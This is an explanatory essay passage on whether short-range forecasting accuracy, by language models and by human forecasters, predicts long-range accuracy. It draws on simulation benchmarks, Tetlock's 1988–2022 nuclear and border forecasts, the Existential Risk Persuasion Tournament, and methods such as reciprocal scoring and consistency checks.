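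Both strong and weak models did poorly at this, so choosing a weaker model would not have given officials a trustworthy range. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest horizons, about half of the civilizations ended up with less money than the models' 10th-percentile forecast, when only a tenth should have.

Models sometimes state reasonable ranges, however. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), six models predicted the results of economic studies. Their 80% ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results for five of the models, and 65.3% for the sixth, GPT-5.1. These results are effects measured on a standard scale, with no exponential trend that could carry them far outside a range.

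### Selected cases and older models

The COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation series all come from periods when a trend reversed. Forecasters who allowed for continued growth therefore score worse on them, even if that was the right judgment at the time.

Suppose the high outcome in the first example has a 20% chance. Forecaster B, whose 90th percentile is 1,000, has an average loss of 0.8 × 90 = 72. Forecaster A, whose 90th percentile is 200, has an average loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 720 = 152, so B is better. But if a researcher tests them only on cases where growth stopped, A loses 10 each time and B loses 90.

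Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these three datasets can't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles and Freeciv data are better in this respect, because the researchers did not choose cases because they contained a reversal. But every measles epidemic eventually ends, so the measles data contain no lasting growth.

Another limit is that nearly all the models had their reasoning set to the minimum for the tests on epidemics, prices and other series. The available evidence suggests that more reasoning would not have caught the absurd forecasts. In Freeciv, where models used their default settings, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 that reasoned before answering, although with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.073). When the researchers reran three strong models with extended reasoning on 300 measles series, the errors at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed.

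The strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, with an ECI score of 155, and several stronger ones have since appeared. Earlier examples of inverse scaling often involved misleading details that distracted larger models, and in many cases the effect disappeared when models became larger still. Merrill and colleagues think their result is different because the strongest models they tested were among the worst, but that was also true of the earlier examples before the trend reversed.

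### Newer models on a gentler scale

Nobody appears to have published a direct rerun with newer models. The closest test is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which also uses Freeciv and five quantiles. It covers 11 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Stronger models mostly made better forecasts of quantities. The rank correlation between forecasting performance and a general capability index from Artificial Analysis is about 0.84, calculated from the published scores.

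This does not show that newer models have overcome the problem, because Li and colleagues' scoring method would largely hide it. They measured money and population on a logarithmic scale, which counts ratios instead of absolute differences. If the outcome is 100, a 90th percentile of 100,000 gets 111 times the penalty of one of 1,000 on the ordinary scale, but only three times the penalty on the logarithmic one. They also limited how badly a model could score on each group of quantities in any one world.

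Both scales can be reasonable. The logarithmic version of CRPS is still a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who believes there is a 90% chance of less than 1,000 gold should report 90% on either scale. The scales differ only in how severely they penalize errors. A planner who pays for every unnecessary megawatt should care about absolute differences, while someone who wants to know whether a model's estimate is roughly the right size may prefer ratios.

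The method of averaging can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) averages CRPS values with a geometric mean and finds that three language models beat three specialized forecasting models. For losses of 10, 10, 10 and 10,000, the ordinary mean is about 2,500 and the geometric mean is about 56. The geometric mean keeps one very large loss from deciding the result, but the score is no longer proper, so a forecaster might score better by stating something other than its true belief.

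### From forecasts to interventions and advice

Li and colleagues also tested something closer to the officials' decision, which is what happens if someone intervenes. They changed one thing in a saved game, such as a civilization's money or its attitude to a rival, and ran the game both with and without the change. The models had to predict the difference. The score is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the actual effects)

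A model that always predicts no effect scores 0. If an intervention adds 10 cities and the model predicts 25, it scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, despite getting the direction right. In the standard games, all 11 models scored below zero, although ten of them predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and the lowest score was −0.65. The models also reacted about as strongly to irrelevant changes as to real ones.

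In a smaller test with yes/no questions, Lee and colleagues found that all nine models made better forecasts once they knew about an intervention, such as a change of government. An adviser might therefore be right that a carbon tax would help nuclear power but badly wrong about how much.

Finally, Li and colleagues let four models advise an AI player. The player wrote a plan, an adviser revised it, and the game ran for 20 turns. The table shows how close each adviser came to the best achievable score on three kinds of test, and how much its advice changed the player's result compared with letting the player review its own plan:

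| Adviser | Forecasts | Hidden traits and rules | Effects of interventions | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | +1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | −0.66 |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four and gave the worst advice. The models ranked in the same order on advice as on the test of hidden traits and rules, which measures whether a model can work out things like how aggressive a rival is. Four advisers are far too few to establish a link, since two rankings of four match by chance one time in 24, and any of three tests could have matched. The advice also covered only 20 turns of a game. But officials would learn little about an arms-control adviser from its good record of forecasting demand if the quality of its advice depended mainly on understanding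 the other side.

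## Human forecasters: does short-range accuracy carry over to long-range questions?

Competent AI forecasters have existed for only a few years, so nobody can yet compare their short-range and long-range accuracy in the real world. Human forecasts go back much further, and some from 1988 and 1997 were precise enough to score 25 years later. In this small body of evidence, short-range accuracy carried over somewhat to long-range questions on the same topic. In a later and larger tournament, short-range accuracy was almost no help in deciding whose views on the rest of the century to believe.

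These results may not apply to AI. A person who forecast well in 1988 was much the same forecaster ten years later, but a company may replace the model behind its AI system several times a year. People and models also make different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 put Brazilian prices seven million times too high, an error few economists would have made. Researchers can't settle whether the results apply by giving a current model the 1988 questions, because its training data includes what happened next.

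### The shortage of usable records

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that vague wording was a problem, but that even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from age 15.

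Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but the study created new problems by scoring every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. It was scored as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Muehlhauser thought the best evidence came from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting studies since the 1980s. In Tetlock's first large project, experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and forecasts mostly for three to five years ahead accounted for about 13%. Accuracy was low to begin with and fell only slightly, though people often cite the project as showing that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years.

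His later Good Judgment Project identified the first superforecasters. They were on the right side of 50% about as often a year before a question closed as four months before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year ahead. The superforecasters' short-range skill therefore extended to at least a year, still far short of the officials' 20 years.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

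Tetlock's first project also included a few questions with much longer horizons. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last of these questions came due in 2022.

In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four were specialists, meaning they had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons or strategy. In 1997, another 34 forecasters, including 11 specialists, answered similar questions. They also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation, a subject on which nine of them were specialists. The non-specialists, whom the table calls generalists, were well-educated people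 from other fields.

These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
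| Borders, base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the rule takes some skill.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both the generalists and the rule. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the candidates that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' advantage therefore did not come from predicting danger everywhere. On borders, specialists had no advantage at any horizon.

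Errors also grew faster on borders, by 0.005 a year, than on nuclear weapons, by 0.002. This is partly because borders changed in 23% of cases within 25 years but only 10% within five, so there were more changes to miss. But border forecasts also lost more of their advantage over the base-rate rule. Their error was about 36% lower than the rule's at ten years and only 12% lower at 25. For specialists on nuclear weapons, the advantage fell from about 67% to 50%.

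Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasters had better science to draw on, since the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. If so, the officials should consider how well anyone understands the subject, as well as how good the adviser's record is. Reactor construction may be more like bomb-building, and public support for nuclear power more like secession.

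### How much carried over

The study partly supports extrapolating from short-range to long-range accuracy within a topic. The group that did better on nuclear weapons at five years also did better at 25, and the two groups were level on borders at both ranges. Officials could reasonably give some weight to an adviser's five-year record on energy when judging its 20-year energy forecast, but they would have less reason to rely on a record from another field.

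However, some of this continuity is built into the questions. A 25-year forecast includes the first five years, so an early event counts at every horizon. Only India and Pakistan (in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006) became declared nuclear powers. Both sets of forecasters answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea, but only the 1988 set answered one about India, which makes five positive cases. Pakistan's test came about a year after the 1997 forecasts, yet it counts as a success for the 25-year forecasts that predicted it.

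Only one of the five cases, North Korea's test, happened more than ten years after the forecast. It came 18 years after 13 people gave their probabilities in 1988. Four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, which may be one reason the border questions were so much harder at 25 years. There is therefore very little evidence that specialists can foresee a change in the second or third decade, although they were also better at identifying countries that would not change.

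The comparison is between groups, so it does not show that the individuals with the best five-year scores also had the best 25-year scores. It covers only two topics, too few to establish a general link between an early advantage and slower decline. Forecasters also worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country and choosing from a scale with steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero.

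Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that this choice favored the forecasters. The nuclear results are evidence against the strongest version of some scholars' view that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They provide little evidence of how often such forecasting succeeds, because the questions were not a random sample of all the ones that matter.

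The 1997 group also estimated the risk that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war occurred in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups held nearly the same views of the next 50 or 100 years, so the specialists' record can't help anyone choose between them over that period. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. A single event can reverse a ranking when the event is rare and forecasters disagree mainly about how rare it is. The same applies to a serious reactor accident.

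### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions would resolve within a few years, and others concerned the risk of catastrophe or extinction by 2100. The organizers rewarded participants for arguments that persuaded others.

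By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each person's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result compares short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs, not with long-range accuracy. Nobody knows how accurate the beliefs about 2100 are. Suppose two forecasters with excellent short-range records both put the risk of a catastrophe at 5%, and two with poor records put it at 1% and 9%. Both pairs average 5%, so the correlation between short-range accuracy and belief is zero. But if the true risk is 5%, the two with excellent records are right about the long-range question and the other two are wrong.

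Even the outcome would not show that 5% was the better judgment. If there is no catastrophe, the forecaster who said 1% gets the best score of the four, and if there is one, the forecaster who said 9% does. It would take many such questions to show that 5% was better.

The correlations do show that short-range accuracy was unrelated to which side of the argument a forecaster took. Someone trying to choose between the high and low estimates by following the most accurate forecasters would have found them on both sides. Officials could face the same problem if several AI advisers with similar records disagreed about the nuclear programme.

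### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but experts did better on four measures of AI progress. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. The largest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

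On green technology, the superforecasters did better than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, but the experts' estimate was nearly twice the superforecasters'.

In each of these cases, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Seemingly better judgment on one subject may therefore reflect a general expectation of fast or slow change that happened to suit that subject. An adviser that usually expects little change could build a good record on slow-moving questions and then miss a transformation of the energy system.

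Individual participants also failed to beat simple rules that predict either no change or a continuation of the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that persisted. But these rules fail when a trend breaks, as in the simulated epidemics where strong models extended early growth much too far.

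Combining forecasts improved accuracy. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did not beat trend extrapolation. In the 25-year study, averaging helped most at the longest horizon. These results modestly support consulting several advisers, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

### Could the tournament have missed a connection?

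A strong relation between measured accuracy and beliefs about 2100 would probably have shown up. If all 169 people answered, the margin of error around a correlation of zero is about ±0.15.

A moderate relation between underlying skill and beliefs is harder to rule out. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, especially when several concern the same burst of AI progress. Noise weakens correlations, as it did in the Kickstarter tournament. If, hypothetically, skill accounted for 40% of the variance in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as only 0.15.

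The participants were also a select group, and a narrow range of ability shrinks correlations further. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, while the most and least accurate participant groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The 0.18 figure overstates how alike the participants were, because individuals within each group must have differed by more than that. Still, the tournament mostly compared good forecasters with each other, so it can't show what would happen in a more mixed group.

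The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. Researchers will then be able to test whether the people who were most accurate over three years were also the most accurate over eight. This test will be more useful than the present comparison because it will compare two measures of accuracy.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Researchers have looked for ways to score long-range forecasts before the outcome is known. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say.

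Suppose the officials want to know how much a nuclear programme would lower electricity prices in 2046. No outcome will settle this, because they will see prices either with the programme or without it, but not both. They could randomly divide a group of excellent forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate, and ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median answer. If the first team's median is a 12% reduction, a member of the second team who predicted 15% is off by three percentage points and can learn this the same day.

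Reciprocal scoring is meant to make forecasters answer honestly by rewarding them for predicting another team's answer. If they expect that team to think carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to work out a careful one themselves. But if everyone expects the others to give a lazy answer, such as 50%, then 50% becomes the best prediction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that organizers need rules that discourage both collusion and low-effort guessing. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they also help to predict real outcomes.

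The first test of reciprocal scoring was encouraging. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different scoring methods on questions whose outcomes became known. Those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that this experiment did not quite test the proposal. The participants predicted the forecasts of separately recruited superforecasters, who were not trying to predict theirs in return. The superforecasters therefore had no incentive to guess what others would say, which removed the risk that everyone would settle on a lazy answer. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters did predict each other's forecasts of how COVID-19 policies would affect the number of deaths.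 That topic is much closer to the officials' question, but there is no known answer to check the forecasts against.

The most serious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for sharing the group's mistakes. If the organizers of the 2022 tournament had scored participants on how well they predicted the superforecasters' answers, someone who thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025 would have done best to answer 2.3%. The method also discourages beliefs that most well-informed people reject but that turn out to be right, which Felin and Holweg consider essential to strategy.

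The tournament also measured how well participants predicted each other's views. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This could mean that the risk is lower than the others believed, or only that people with typical views find it easier to predict other people's views.

The problem could be worse with AI advisers. Two copies of the same model would predict each other's answers very well without communicating, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Close agreement among them would therefore be weak evidence that they were right about reactors.

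### Checking forecasts for consistency

The other substitute is to check whether an adviser's answers are consistent with each other. This requires neither an outcome nor a second team, and it works at any horizon. Cho and Koshiyama ran a check of this kind when they asked models separately for the chances of success and failure.

Yuan and colleagues, who trained a model to reconcile related forecasts, used three checks. An event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and so must a complete list of alternatives. An event that includes another must be at least as likely. Their comparisons with other methods show that consistency and accuracy don't always improve together:

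| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −83% to −86% | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −42% to −53% | −6.6% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the answers consistent | −100% | −2.8% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the answers | −100% | +4.0% |

The untrained model removed every inconsistency the researchers measured but made the forecasts less accurate. An official who checked only for consistency would have preferred its answers to the trained model's.

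Although consistency checks can expose a careless adviser, they can't detect one with a coherent but mistaken view of the world, because many sets of answers are consistent and most of them are wrong. For example, an adviser could give a 90% chance that the reactors will be running by 2036, a 95% chance by 2038, and a 5% chance that they will come later or never. These figures would be consistent even if the true chance for 2036 were 20%.

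For long-range questions, a useful check is whether a forecast rises sensibly with time. If the risk of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the risk over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues applied this formula to the 1988 and 1997 forecasts. When forecasters put the risk at 10% or more over the first five years, their estimates for longer periods usually rose more slowly than the formula implies. In these cases, the nuclear specialists, who were also the more accurate forecasters, came closest to the formula. Across all the forecasts, however, expertise made no significant difference to how closely people followed it (p = 0.31).

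The formula assumes a constant risk, but the risk may change over time. Suppose an AI adviser puts the chance of a serious reactor accident at 10% over five years and 12% over 20. These figures pass the third check of Yuan and colleagues because the longer period has the higher probability. A constant risk would give 34% over 20 years. The adviser's figures imply that if the first five years pass without an accident, the chance of one in the next 15 is only about 2%. The adviser may have misjudged how risk accumulates, or it may have based its figures on the oldest reactors closing within five years. The officials would have to ask it which, and then judge the explanation.
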